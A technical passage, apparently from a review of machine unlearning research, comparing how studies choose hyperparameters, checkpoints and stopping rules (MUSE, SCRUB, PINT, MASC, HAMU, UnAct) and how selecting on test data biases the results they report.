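The MUSE stopping rule needs only one number from the retrained model, its knowledge score on the retain set. The rule ends a run at the first epoch where the unlearned model scores below that number, or after ten epochs if that never happens. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025) applied the rule in *SEPS*, which studies whether unlearned models can answer a retained question and withhold a forgotten fact in the same prompt.

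The damage the rule allows depends on how far the original model scores above the retrained model. On the MUSE news task, the original model scores 55.2 and the retrained model 55.0, so a loss of more than 0.2 points ends the run. On the Harry Potter task, the original model scores 66.9 and the retrained model 74.5. The original is already below the limit, so a run should stop after one epoch unless unlearning raises the retain score by at least 7.6 points.

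The rule also keeps the first checkpoint below the limit, not the one before it. In Lee and colleagues' news results, the four methods that combine gradient ascent or NPO with a retain loss ended with retain scores between 27.3 and 45.4, far below 55.0. Checking more often than once per epoch would reduce this overshoot.

A developer without a retrained model could use the original model's score as the limit instead. This would hardly change the limit on the news task but would lower it by 7.6 points on the Harry Potter task.

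The rule uses test data, because the retain score that stops the run is also MUSE's reported utility score. The bias probably works against the method here, since a retain score that is low by chance can trigger the stop, so the reported utility will tend to be slightly too low. The rule ignores the forgetting scores, so it can't select a checkpoint because its forgetting score is good by chance.

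On TOFU, Jeung and colleagues used a rule that needs no retrained model. They trained each method for five and for ten epochs and kept the version with the higher harmonic mean of utility, forgetting and a score for mixed prompts. They also report these scores as results, so the rule selects on the test data. The bias should be small with two candidates. The factor m_k is 0.56 for two equally good candidates, compared with 2.00 for 27.

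### Three hundred trials per method

Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, compared 18 unlearning methods on five image datasets and made more use of the retrained model. For each method, dataset and type of network, they ran three searches of 100 trials, each starting from a model with different initial weights. The searches minimised four terms, which add up to

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,|R_u - R_r| + \tfrac{1}{3}\,|F_u - F_r| + \tfrac{1}{3}\,|V_u - V_r| + |2a - 1|.$$

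R, F and V are the accuracies on the retain set, the forget set and the validation images. The subscript *u* stands for the unlearned model and *r* for the retrained one. In the last term, *a* is the accuracy of a membership inference attack at telling forget images from validation images. This term is zero when *a* is 50%, and it doesn't involve a retrained model.

The weights make the attack count for much more than the accuracy gaps. If the attack is right 55% of the time, the last term is 0.10. A single accuracy gap would have to reach 30 percentage points to contribute as much. The search therefore depends heavily on a measurement that a developer without a retrained model could also make.

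Cadet and colleagues used the validation images for the search and separate test images for the final evaluation, so they could not choose a setting because of a lucky test score. Both stages used the same forget images, which suits a privacy request.

Few developers would have enough compute for the search, even if someone gave them the retrained model. If an unlearning method takes a twentieth as long as retraining, 300 trials take as long as 15 retrainings. The searches and final runs produced 50,220 unlearned models across all methods, datasets and networks.

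### Choosing with and without the retrained model

Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *UnAct*, tested whether tuning needs the retrained model at all. Their method makes an image classifier forget a class by weakening the internal units that respond most strongly to it. They compared UnAct with SSD (selective synaptic dampening), which weakens the weights that matter much more for the forget images than for the training data as a whole, and with LFSSD, a version of SSD that needs no labels. Their selection score is

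$$\Delta = |A_r - A_r^{\text{retrained}}| + |A_f - A_f^{\text{retrained}}|,$$

where A_r and A_f are accuracy on test images of the retained and forgotten classes, in percentage points. They tried 100 settings for UnAct and 90 for each of the others, then chose the one with the lowest average Δ over five forgotten classes. They made this choice separately for each of three datasets and reported Δ on the same test images.

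When the request covers a whole class, a researcher can predict that the retrained model's forget accuracy will be zero, because a classifier won't output a class it never saw. Muizz and colleagues used this fact in a second rule, which keeps only settings with a forget accuracy of zero and picks the one with the highest retain accuracy. The two rules chose the same setting in eight of nine combinations of method and dataset. The exception was UnAct on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, where Δ rose from 0.08 to 0.11.

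The second rule still used the test images used for the reported results. Muizz and colleagues write that their comparison shows "that retraining is unnecessary, not that the selection is held-out". The shortcut also doesn't work for requests to forget individual photos. In the NeurIPS competition, the retrained model got 85.6% of the forgotten photos right, a figure nobody could have known before retraining.

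Selecting on the test images may have affected the closest comparisons. On CIFAR-10, UnAct beat LFSSD by 0.03 points, or about three of the 9,000 retained test images. The larger differences between settings can't be due to luck. For example, raising one SSD hyperparameter from 8 to 10 on CIFAR-10 increased Δ from 0.29 to 93.49. The chosen settings also worked on three other classes, with Δ between 0.04 and 1.25 for all three methods. Muizz and colleagues had picked those classes because earlier work reported that SSD failed on them.

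Two models can behave differently even when Δ is small. Muizz and colleagues built a trivial baseline that only stops the classifier from predicting the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10 its Δ was 0.09, almost the same as UnAct's. But UnAct assigned the same class as the retrained model to 31.4% of the forgotten images, while the baseline did so for 62.4%. A rule based on Δ can't detect this difference. Triantafillou and colleagues likewise found that methods with similar gaps in forget accuracy could differ greatly in a more detailed comparison of the models' outputs.

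### Tuning on the NeurIPS competition's score

The competition used a stricter and much more expensive measure of distance. The organisers compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones, because training the same network twice with different random seeds gives slightly different models. For each forgotten photo, they looked at how confident each model was in the correct answer and searched for the thresholds that best separated the two groups. A method earned more points when the groups were harder to separate. The average over all the forgotten photos is the forgetting score 𝓕, and the final score also accounts for lost accuracy:

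$$\text{final score} = \mathcal{F} \times \frac{\text{retain accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{retain accuracy, retrained}} \times \frac{\text{test accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{test accuracy, retrained}}$$

Teams could see their scores on a public leaderboard and revise their methods. To limit over-fitting, the organisers divided the data into new forget and retain sets before the final ranking. They also kept the photos, the models and some details of the attacks hidden from the teams.

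Afterwards, Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven leading entries with existing methods, which they first tuned for the task "optimistically", by choosing the settings with the highest final score. Most of these methods had 27 settings, and they evaluated each setting ten times with 512 unlearned models each time, which required 27 × 10 × 512 = 138,240 unlearning runs per method.

They describe no separate data for this tuning, so selection bias probably inflates the existing methods' scores somewhat. Several competition entries still scored higher, and this bias can't explain their lead.

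The entries had a different advantage because their developers had spent up to eleven weeks improving a score based on the same metric, while the designers of the older methods may have had other goals. New forget sets don't remove this advantage, because the metric stays the same. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge it and say they tuned the older methods generously to compensate. They add that tuning with so much compute is not always practical, and they call for ways to select models that use less.

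### Estimating the target without retraining

Kurmanji and colleagues proposed one such way in 2023, for their method SCRUB. SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set. This can push the forget error too high for a privacy request, so they added a "rewinding" step:

1. Collect validation images with the same mix of classes as the forget set.
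2. Run SCRUB and save a checkpoint after each epoch.
3. Measure the last checkpoint's error on the validation images.
4. Return to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that number.

Suppose the last checkpoint gets 14% of the validation images wrong, and the forget errors after each of four epochs are 3%, 9%, 15% and 40%. The rule picks the third checkpoint because its forget error is closest to 14%. The idea is that the last checkpoint has forgotten as much as it can, so it can classify similar new images only by using what it learned from the retain set. A retrained model would have to classify the forget images in the same way.

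This estimate needs neither a retrained model nor test data, but it depends on the last checkpoint still working well. If unlearning has damaged the model's general performance, the validation error rises and the rule picks a checkpoint that has forgotten too much. SCRUB reduces this risk by ending with extra training on the retain set. The developer also needs unseen examples that resemble the forget set, which are easy to find for a class of images but may not exist for an unusual medical record.

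Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, use a similar comparison to choose hyperparameters. They studied how unlearning changes with the width of a neural network, and each width needed its own settings. Their rule minimises

$$S = (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{goal}} + \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\; E_{\text{val}}^{\text{unlearned}} - E_{\text{val}}^{\text{original}}\bigr).$$

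The second part is the increase in validation error, weighted by λ (which here is not the retain weight). For privacy, S_goal is the absolute difference between the model's average losses on the forget set and on validation images from the same classes. For bias removal, S_goal is minus the forget error, so a higher forget error gives a better score unless validation error rises too much.

The privacy score compares only average losses, but an attacker can use the losses of individual images. If half of the forget images have a loss of 0, the other half have a loss of 4, and every validation image has a loss of 2, both averages are 2 and the score is perfect. Yet an attacker could completely separate the forget images from the validation images. Alon and Dar test for this kind of failure with a membership inference attack on separate test images.

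The researchers used validation images from outside both the training and the test data. They retrained 291 models for the study, but their selection rule doesn't use them. They tried 100 settings for SCRUB on the larger networks and only five for a method that trains on random labels, so they had more chances to find a good setting for SCRUB.

The rules that avoid retraining are not always the ones that avoid the test data:

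| Rule | Needs a retrained model | Chooses by reported test scores |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE stopping rule | Yes, for one score | Yes, the retain score |
| Jeung and colleagues on TOFU | No | Yes |
| Cadet and colleagues | Yes | No, uses validation images |
| Muizz and colleagues, lowest Δ | Yes | Yes |
| Muizz and colleagues, second rule | No | Yes |
| Tuning of older methods after the competition | Yes, 512 of them | Yes |
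| SCRUB rewinding | No | No, uses validation images |
| Alon and Dar | No | No, uses validation images |

The last column leaves aside scores on the forget set itself, which several of these rules use for both selection and reporting.

### Tuning once and reusing the settings

A developer could also retrain a model once, tune an unlearning method against it, and reuse the settings for later requests. Triantafillou and colleagues consider this approach and write that it would require strong evidence that a method's performance doesn't change unexpectedly on new forget sets or datasets.

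The three extra classes in the UnAct study suggest that settings can carry over between classes of one dataset. Muizz and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which they chose the settings on two datasets and used them on a third. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and CIFAR-20 groups the same images into 20. The table shows Δ, where lower is better:

| Method | Settings chosen on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
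|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | The same dataset | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| SSD | The other two | 31.23 | 0.54 | 32.42 |
| LFSSD | The same dataset | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| LFSSD | The other two | 93.72 | 0.45 | 20.58 |
| UnAct | The same dataset | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| UnAct | The other two | 1.37 | 0.82 | 3.46 |

On CIFAR-10, LFSSD came within 0.11 points of retraining when it used its own settings, but it failed completely with borrowed ones. UnAct lost much less with borrowed settings, partly because it changes a fixed share of the units in each round, regardless of the dataset.

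The competition methods also varied in how well they transferred. Triantafillou and colleagues applied them to a dataset of handwritten characters, adjusted to resemble the face data in size and structure. An entry that resets 99% of the network's weights did best with its original settings. They found no good setting for the winning entry, even after trying new values for three learning rates. Cadet and colleagues also found the winner less reliable on other datasets and networks, while the second-placed entry was consistently among the best.

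## The case for curves and stopping rules instead of one hand-picked checkpoint

The selection rules in the previous sections all leave one model per method in the results table. Researchers can avoid picking that model by its final scores if they publish a trade-off curve covering all the candidates, or if they use a method with a built-in stopping rule that yields a single model per run.

### Ranking methods by the area under a curve

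Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) introduced a method called PINT in *Forget What Comes Next* and published curves with it. They distrust single checkpoints because each shows only one point of a method's trade-off. They also cite Dorna and colleagues on a second problem, that changing the selection rule can change which method ranks first.

A language model predicts each token from an internal representation of the preceding text. PINT trains the model so that its representations of forget-set text contain as little information as possible about the next token. A retain loss keeps the representations of other texts close to the original ones, and a weight λ sets the strength of forgetting.

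Shkabrii and colleagues compared PINT with gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL on eight tasks from TOFU, MUSE, WMDP and a test with poisoned training data. They ran about 2,400 settings, which took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 chips. For each method, they widened the hyperparameter ranges until the runs covered everything from a barely changed model to one that reached the forgetting target. A setting is on a method's frontier if no other setting of that method has both more forgetting and more utility.

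To rank the methods, they put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Forgetting F is 0 for the original model and 1 at the target, which is the retrained model's score on TOFU and MUSE and random guessing on WMDP. Utility U is a fraction of the original model's utility. The area under the frontier is then

$$A = \int_0^1 \max\{\,U_i : F_i \ge x\,\}\;dx,$$

so each level of forgetting *x* contributes the best utility among the settings that forget at least that much. A method that reaches the target without losing utility has an area of 1. PINT's mean area was 0.95, and no other method exceeded 0.90.

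The area is a useful summary, but readers also need the curve, because a method with a larger area isn't always better for a particular job. Suppose method A has one setting with F = 0.8 and U = 1.0 and another with F = 1.0 and U = 0.6. Its area is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. Method B has a single setting with F = 1.0 and U = 0.85, so its area is 0.85. A developer who must reach the target of F = 1.0 should choose B, because it keeps 85% of the utility there, compared with 60% for A.

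The curve also depends on the two measurements used to draw it. On the MUSE news task, every method lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as the retrained model. When Shkabrii and colleagues instead measured word-for-word reproduction in the same runs, PINT reached the retrained model's level with 91% of its utility left. On TOFU, NPO and UNDIAL rose above the original model's utility because they fine-tune on retain answers that also appear in the utility test. Shkabrii and colleagues counted any utility above the original's as 100%, so the two methods gained no area from the excess.

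### A frontier keeps the luckiest points

The PINT frontiers use the same benchmark scores that the study reports, so selection bias can arise at every level of forgetting. Noise can also create an apparent trade-off where none exists. If 27 candidates are equally good and their errors on the two tests are independent, the true frontier is a single point, but the measured frontier has on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/27, or about 3.9, points. A reader might conclude from this small curve that the method can trade utility for forgetting.

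The test with poisoned data shows how luck could affect a real frontier. During pretraining, researchers had added random noise to the input of some texts, and a statistical test detects whether a model trained on that noise. Shkabrii and colleagues tried to unlearn 48 of these texts. For a model that never saw the noise, their detectability score averages zero, but with 48 texts it has a standard deviation of 0.083. A model whose true detectability is 0.1 therefore has about a 12% chance of scoring zero or less. Each method had nine runs of about 200 steps, evaluated every 25 steps, which gives about 72 candidates per method.

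PINT kept 91% of the original utility when it made the poison undetectable, while the best competitor kept only 63%. Every method had the same number of runs, so luck is unlikely to explain the 28-point gap. Smaller differences are less convincing. Each MUSE score uses 100 questions, and in Di Gennaro and colleagues' experiments on the news task, the retain score had a standard deviation of about 3 points for most methods, or 5% of the original score. Differences of 1% in area on such a task are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

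On the other tasks, the searches also differed in scope. Gradient ascent had one hyperparameter to tune (the learning rate), PINT had two, and SimNPO had four or five. Shkabrii and colleagues added values wherever a small change in a hyperparameter sharply changed the results, so the test scores also influenced where the search was densest. An extra setting can raise a measured frontier but never lower it. To compare a method with 60 settings to one with 20, a researcher could repeatedly draw 20 of the 60 at random and average the resulting areas.

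Held-out questions would remove most of the luck that comes from the test questions. The researcher would find the frontier settings on validation questions, then plot the test scores of all those settings, including any that no longer lie on the frontier. Training runs also involve luck, and the PINT search used one seed for all methods, so a setting that did well once might do worse in a second run. The researcher can check for this by repeating the frontier settings with other seeds, but not by using new questions. Shkabrii and colleagues used three seeds in some later experiments. In one, PINT lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to an average of 27.6%, with a variation of 0.9 points.

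A developer who wants to release a model must still pick one point on the curve. Shkabrii and colleagues also had to pick one for each method when they tested whether forgotten tokens were still recoverable from the model's internal activations. They chose the setting whose forgetting was closest to the retrained model's, a selection rule like those in the previous section.

### Equal utility by mixing weights

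A study can also compare methods at one level of utility, as Koh and colleagues did when they matched MMLU accuracy on WMDP. Finding a setting with the right utility can take many runs. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, instead adjust each model after unlearning by mixing its weights with the original ones:

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

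The comparison uses a mixture of the original and unlearned models, where α = 0 gives the original model and α = 1 gives the unlearned one. A binary search finds the largest α at which the mixture keeps 90% or 95% of the original model's extraction strength on retained examples, depending on the model. The search starts at 0.5, moves to 0.75 if that mixture keeps enough and to 0.25 otherwise, and continues to halve the interval. The final comparison is of extraction strength on the forget set, where lower is better.

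These are their results for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 5% of TOFU's authors:

| Method, after mixing | Extraction strength, retained examples | Extraction strength, forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.828 | 0.774 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| GradDiff | 0.743 | 0.339 |
| KL Min | 0.721 | 0.095 |
| NPO | 0.721 | 0.110 |
| RMU | 0.711 | 0.403 |

Without mixing, gradient ascent brought both scores close to zero, so it looked excellent on the forget set but useless on everything else. Mixing removed the damage, but also most of the forgetting.

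The methods' utility levels are only roughly equal. The minimum for this model was 90% of 0.828, or 0.745, but four of the five methods ended below it. This can happen because the search returns the last mixture it tried, even if that mixture missed the minimum. Gradient ascent stayed well above the minimum, so part of its poor forgetting score may come from a stricter utility requirement.

Mixing doesn't correct a misleading forgetting score either. With the smaller model Phi-1.5 and the same 5% task, gradient ascent reduced extraction strength on the original forget questions from 0.562 to 0.296, the lowest score. On paraphrased questions, extraction strength barely changed, from 0.237 to 0.235. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to overfitting.

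The search for α uses only the retained examples, so it can't favor a mixture whose forgetting score is good by chance. Wang and colleagues also set aside 400 retained examples for evaluation and didn't use them in unlearning. But they chose each method's hyperparameters with the same framework, and that step compares forgetting scores. The published forgetting scores are therefore the best of several settings and can still contain selection bias.

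A mixture is also a different model from the one the unlearning method produced. Some methods may rank higher because their weights mix well with the original ones. This is a fair advantage if developers are willing to release the mixture, which Wang and colleagues suggest as a practical use.

### MASC stops when the forgotten tokens no longer dominate

A stopping rule ends training when a set condition is met, which removes the need to compare saved checkpoints. MASC (margin self-correction), from Di Gennaro and colleagues, stops when the model no longer strongly prefers the forgotten text to the alternatives.

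At each position in a forgotten answer, the software gives the model the true text up to that point. It then compares the logit of the true next token (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) with the logits of the *k* most likely alternatives. In the simplest version, the margin is

$$m = z_{\text{true}} - \log \sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top } k} e^{z_v}.$$

The corresponding probability, 1/(1 + e^(−m)), is the true token's share when only that token and the *k* alternatives are possible. Suppose the true token has a logit of 8 and two alternatives have 6 and 5. The margin is 8 − 6.31 = 1.69, and the true token's share is 84%. If the limit ρ is 70%, this position violates it. If training lowers the true token's logit to 6.5, the margin falls to 0.19 and the share to 55%, so the position no longer violates the limit.

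The forget loss acts only on tokens that are above the limit or just below it, and a retain loss keeps the model's other predictions close to the original ones. At regular checks, the software takes 8 to 16 forget examples from outside the current training batch and averages the share of violations in each to get the violation rate. The run ends at the first check where this rate is no higher than a tolerance α (not the mixing weight α above). On TOFU, α is 47.5%, so a run can end with almost half of the forget tokens still above the limit.

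This can be enough to prevent exact reproduction, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Di Gennaro and colleagues proved that if at least a share 1 − α of an answer's *T* tokens are within the limit, then

$$P(\text{exact answer}) \le \rho^{\lceil (1-\alpha)T \rceil},$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The table applies their published settings to an answer of 20 tokens. On the news task, MASC multiplies the logits by 5 before the comparison, which tightens the limit in the bound from 0.70 to 0.54.

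| Task | Limit in the bound | Tolerance α | Tokens within the limit | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 0.70 | 47.5% | 11 of 20 | 2.0% |
| MUSE news | 0.54 | 55% | 9 of 20 | 0.4% |
| MUSE Harry Potter | 0.50 | 10% | 18 of 20 | 0.0004% |

The bound applies to a single answer, but the stopping rule averages the violation rate over several. For example, if one 20-token answer has no violations and another has 19, their average violation rate is 47.5%, so training would stop on TOFU. The second answer has only one token within the limit, so the bound only guarantees that the answer's probability is at most 70%. The bound also covers only the exact wording, and Di Gennaro and colleagues note that it doesn't control what the model reveals in other words.

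In the reported experiments on TOFU, MASC took 88 seconds, compared with 542 for SimNPO and 907 for GradDiff, and had the highest utility of all the methods. Across five seeds, it stopped after 80 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5. The amount of forgetting was much less stable: ROUGE overlap with the forgotten answers averaged 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.14, while no other method's standard deviation exceeded 0.03. Two runs can evidently stop at about the same step and still differ a lot in how much they have forgotten.

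On MUSE's Harry Potter task, the rule stopped close to the ideal point. The model scored 30.9 on questions about the forgotten books, compared with 30.3 for the retrained model, and its retain score fell only from 69.1 to 65.3. On the news task, the forget score fell to 19.4, well below the retrained model's 32.6, and the retain score fell from 54.9 to 23.1. The stopping condition uses only forget tokens, so a collapse in utility doesn't end the run.

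Di Gennaro and colleagues also tested whether they could use the violation rate to decide when to stop other methods. It fell steadily with MASC, but with GradDiff and SimNPO it stayed close to its initial value after the same number of forget tokens, so a run with either method would have continued past the point where MASC stopped. They explain that these methods don't train the model to reduce the violation rate. GradDiff's full run on TOFU took ten times as long as MASC's, so its violation rate might still have fallen later. Even so, researchers can't assume that MASC's rule will work when added to an existing method.

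### HAMU stops when more forgetting would cost utility

*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) bases its stopping rule on the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a loss fastest. The paper's method, HAMU (hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning), requires each step to raise the loss on the forget set by at least Q and to be no longer than R.

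If the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, any step that raises the forget loss enough will also raise the retain loss. For gradients less than 90 degrees apart, Chen and colleagues proved that this happens when

$$\sin\phi < \frac{Q}{R\,\lVert g_f\rVert},$$

where φ is the angle between the gradients and ‖g_f‖ is the length of the forget gradient. The right-hand side is the required increase divided by the largest increase that one step could achieve. With their default settings and gradients of length 1, it equals 0.5, so HAMU stops when the angle falls below 30 degrees. Halving Q would lower the limit to about 14.5 degrees and let the run continue for longer.

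The proof treats the losses as linear over each small step, and the software estimates the gradients from batches of training examples. In a 25-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the rule ended training slightly after utility had started to fall. Chen and colleagues suggest stopping a little before the condition is met, which requires another threshold. In networks with many layers, some layers reach the limit much earlier than others, so they sum the condition over all layers instead of stopping at the first one. They switched the rule off in some experiments to show the hardest cases, so those results are evidence only about HAMU's updates.

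HAMU and MASC stop for different reasons, and each can fail where the other wouldn't. HAMU ends a run when the next step would damage utility, even if the model has unlearned little of the forget set. If the forget and retain data were identical, HAMU would stop before the first step, while MASC would continue until the forgotten tokens were no longer dominant, regardless of the effect on utility.

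### Thresholds can be tuned on test results too

MASC's tolerance α affects only where a run ends, not the training steps before that point. A researcher who tries ten values of α with the same seed is therefore choosing among up to ten checkpoints of one run. If they keep the value with the best test scores, the stopping rule has the same selection bias as picking a checkpoint by hand.

Di Gennaro and colleagues used tolerances of 47.5%, 55% and 10% on their three tasks but don't explain how they chose them. The values may have come from early trials on the same benchmarks. They differ so much that a developer with a new dataset would have little idea where to start and would probably have to run MASC at several tolerances and compare the results.

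The number of alternatives, *k*, also affects what a given tolerance means. A larger *k* adds more terms to the sum in the margin, so the margin falls even if the model's preference for the true token hasn't changed. Di Gennaro and colleagues tested this on TOFU:

| Alternatives *k* | Stopping step | ROUGE overlap with forgotten answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 0.30 | 0.666 |
| 100 | 76 | 0.51 | 0.665 |
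| 1,000 | 74 | 0.64 | 0.662 |

All three runs met their stopping condition, but the model with 1,000 alternatives still shared more than twice as much wording with the forgotten answers as the model with ten. A developer can't tell from the stopping condition alone which model has forgotten enough.

HAMU leaves the choice of Q to the user. A higher Q reaches a given level of forgetting in fewer epochs but preserves less utility. Because Q is a requirement for each step, it doesn't directly specify how much the model will have forgotten at the end. On CIFAR-10, however, the total increase in forget loss was almost exactly proportional to Q when Chen and colleagues applied the requirement layer by layer. A user could therefore estimate the Q needed for a chosen level of forgetting from one trial run. If that run uses validation data or a practice request, the choice of Q doesn't depend on the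 final test scores.

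## How much the selection rule changes the results

A selection rule specifies which score to maximise, which configurations to try, which checkpoints to consider, and which data to compute the score on. Researchers have measured how changing one of the first three affects results. No unlearning study seems to have measured the effect of the fourth directly, by selecting models from the same runs once with test data and once with validation data, and comparing them.

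### Two rankings of the same eight models

Dorna and colleagues scored their eight tuned TOFU models in two ways. One score is the harmonic mean of memorisation (a higher value means less memorisation), privacy and utility. The other is the score they used for tuning, which leaves out privacy.

| Method | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Score with privacy | Score without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
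| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO (trains on invented answers) | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL (trains on "I don't know") | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO (prefers "I don't know" to the true answer) | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
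| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Leaving privacy out of the score moves GradDiff from last place to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. The rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.6, so they tend to rank the methods in opposite orders. Both columns use the same models, so the whole difference comes from the score.

GradDiff does so badly with privacy included because one very low number dominates a harmonic mean:

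$$\frac{3}{1/0.97 + 1/0.00327 + 1/0.79} = \frac{3}{1.0 + 305.8 + 1.3} \approx 0.01$$

The retrained model scores 0.58 with privacy included, higher than any unlearning method. Its tuning score is only 0.47, and six of the eight methods beat it, because that score doesn't penalise over-forgetting. (The published table prints 0.58 in both cases, apparently by mistake.)

GradDiff came last, but it may not be the worst method, because the tuning score left out privacy and better settings may have been rejected. Suppose one of GradDiff's 20 settings had scored 0.40 for memorisation, 0.50 for privacy and 0.95 for utility. Its tuning score would have been 0.56, so it would have been rejected in favour of the selected setting, which scored 0.87. But with privacy included, the rejected setting would have scored 0.54, enough to put GradDiff first.

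Neither ranking measures test-set leakage, because both scores use the forget and utility questions that guided the tuning, with no unused questions for comparison. The results also don't settle whether developers may tune on the forget set, because both rankings use the same data and differ only in the score.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) proves that, without a retrained model, no rule that adds a penalty for over-forgetting to the tuning score can always work. Two deletion requests could produce candidates with identical scores, even though a retrained model would answer 10% of the forget questions correctly for the first request and 40% for the second, where the retained data contain hints. A rule that doesn't use the retrained model must pick the same candidate both times, and that candidate can't match both accuracies. If the retained data contain no hints, the developer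 can estimate the retrained model's accuracy from the current model's performance on similar facts it never learned. The paper classifies TOFU as a case with hints, where this estimate fails.

### A different learning rate, a different winner

Chew and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate reversed the ranking of RMU and KL Min. The model (LLaVA), the data and the score (retain performance minus forget performance on held-out examples) stayed the same. RMU scored higher at 10⁻⁵, where KL Min seemed to do nothing, and KL Min scored higher at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

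Tuning each method separately avoids an arbitrary shared setting, but the result still depends on the range of the search. On LLaVA, Chew and colleagues selected a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods through tuning, and KL Min scored 34.0 points in the final test while RMU scored 17.9. On Qwen, KL Min scored only 0.6 and RMU 31.3, but they tried learning rates only up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ for KL Min on that model, so they never tested the rate that had worked on LLaVA.

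This problem may affect other methods too. Eight of the nine methods have a learning rate, so there were 16 learning-rate searches across the two models. Eleven of them selected the highest rate tried, and one selected the lowest. A wider search might therefore change the ranking again. Learning rates can also have an abrupt effect. When the IDK method was used to make Qwen forget fruits, three of the four rates left accuracy on fill-in-the-blank image questions almost unchanged after eight epochs, and only the highest worked.

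The UnAct study of image classifiers provides another example. Besides choosing settings for each dataset, Muizz and colleagues looked for the single setting with the lowest average Δ (the distance from the retrained model) over all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, this changed the order of the methods:

| Method | Settings chosen for CIFAR-100 | One setting for all three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LFSSD | 0.38 | 3.81 |
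| SSD | 0.51 | 12.29 |
| UnAct | 1.14 | 3.46 |

UnAct goes from last to first. Both columns come from choices made on test images, so the comparison shows the effect of tuning per dataset and doesn't measure leakage.

### Ten more training steps

*H2DF* (Yao, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the checkpoint. Its method, also called H2DF, gives each forget example a target range for its loss, the average negative log-probability per token. A higher loss means the text is less likely under the model. The range runs from the median to the 90th percentile of the losses on similar texts the model never saw. Training raises the loss of examples below the range and lowers the loss of those above it.

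Yao ran this method on the MUSE news task for 50 steps and compared the checkpoints at steps 40 and 50. A second version had no upper limit.

| Version | Step | Forget loss | Retain loss | Examples below range | Examples above range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With upper limit | 40 | 1.530 | 1.598 | 57.5% | 30.0% |
| With upper limit | 50 | 1.800 | 1.852 | 28.0% | 56.0% |
| No upper limit | 40 | 1.711 | 1.790 | 43.5% | 47.0% |
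| No upper limit | 50 | 2.107 | 2.171 | 12.5% | 79.5% |

With the upper limit, the last ten steps raised the forget loss by 0.270, but they also raised the retain loss, measured on the text the model should keep, by 0.254. Perplexity rose by about 30% on both the forget and retain text.

The choice of checkpoint affected retain loss more than the upper limit did. Removing the limit raised the loss by 0.192 at step 40, while ten extra steps raised it by 0.254. A researcher who compared the limited version at step 50 with the unlimited version at step 40 would have found a lower retain loss without the limit, and might have concluded that the limit was harmful. Plotting both checkpoints of each version on a trade-off curve would make this mistake less likely.

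Yao's selection rule picks the checkpoint where the share of forget examples below the range is closest to 50%. It picked step 40 for the first random seed and step 50 for two others. At step 50, the forget loss was 1.800 for the first seed and 0.956 and 1.531 for the others, a wider spread than the difference between the two checkpoints, even though all three runs used the same settings. The run with a loss of 0.956 left 93% of the forget examples below the range. A better selection rule couldn't have corrected this, because the run ended at step 50.

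Such variation makes small differences between methods hard to interpret. Yao computed the official MUSE scores for H2DF and SimNPO with the first seed only. SimNPO did 1.4 points better on verbatim memorisation, and H2DF did about half a point better on retained knowledge.

The effect of checkpoint choice also depends on the method. *RippleBench* (2025) measured accuracy at eight checkpoints per method during unlearning on WMDP's biology task, using subjects at different distances from the target. With RMU, accuracy fell steadily. With ELM, which trains a model to respond as if it knew little about a subject, accuracy near the target fell sharply and then partly recovered. With GradDiff, middle checkpoints sometimes did better than later ones. Always taking the last checkpoint would therefore suit some methods better than others.

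Repeating a run may not reproduce the same checkpoints. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate values during training and is unrelated to saving copies of the model. In theory it shouldn't affect the result, but with the same hyperparameters and seed, switching it on entirely changed how forgetting and utility developed over the run. The general trends held across the models and settings tested, but the best epoch in one run may be a poor choice in another.

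### The 200 screening examples

Yao chose the checkpoints on a fixed "validation screen" of 200 examples and decided on the selection rule before running the full evaluation, to avoid choosing directly on the reported test scores. The reported shares are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that the screen contains 200 forget examples.

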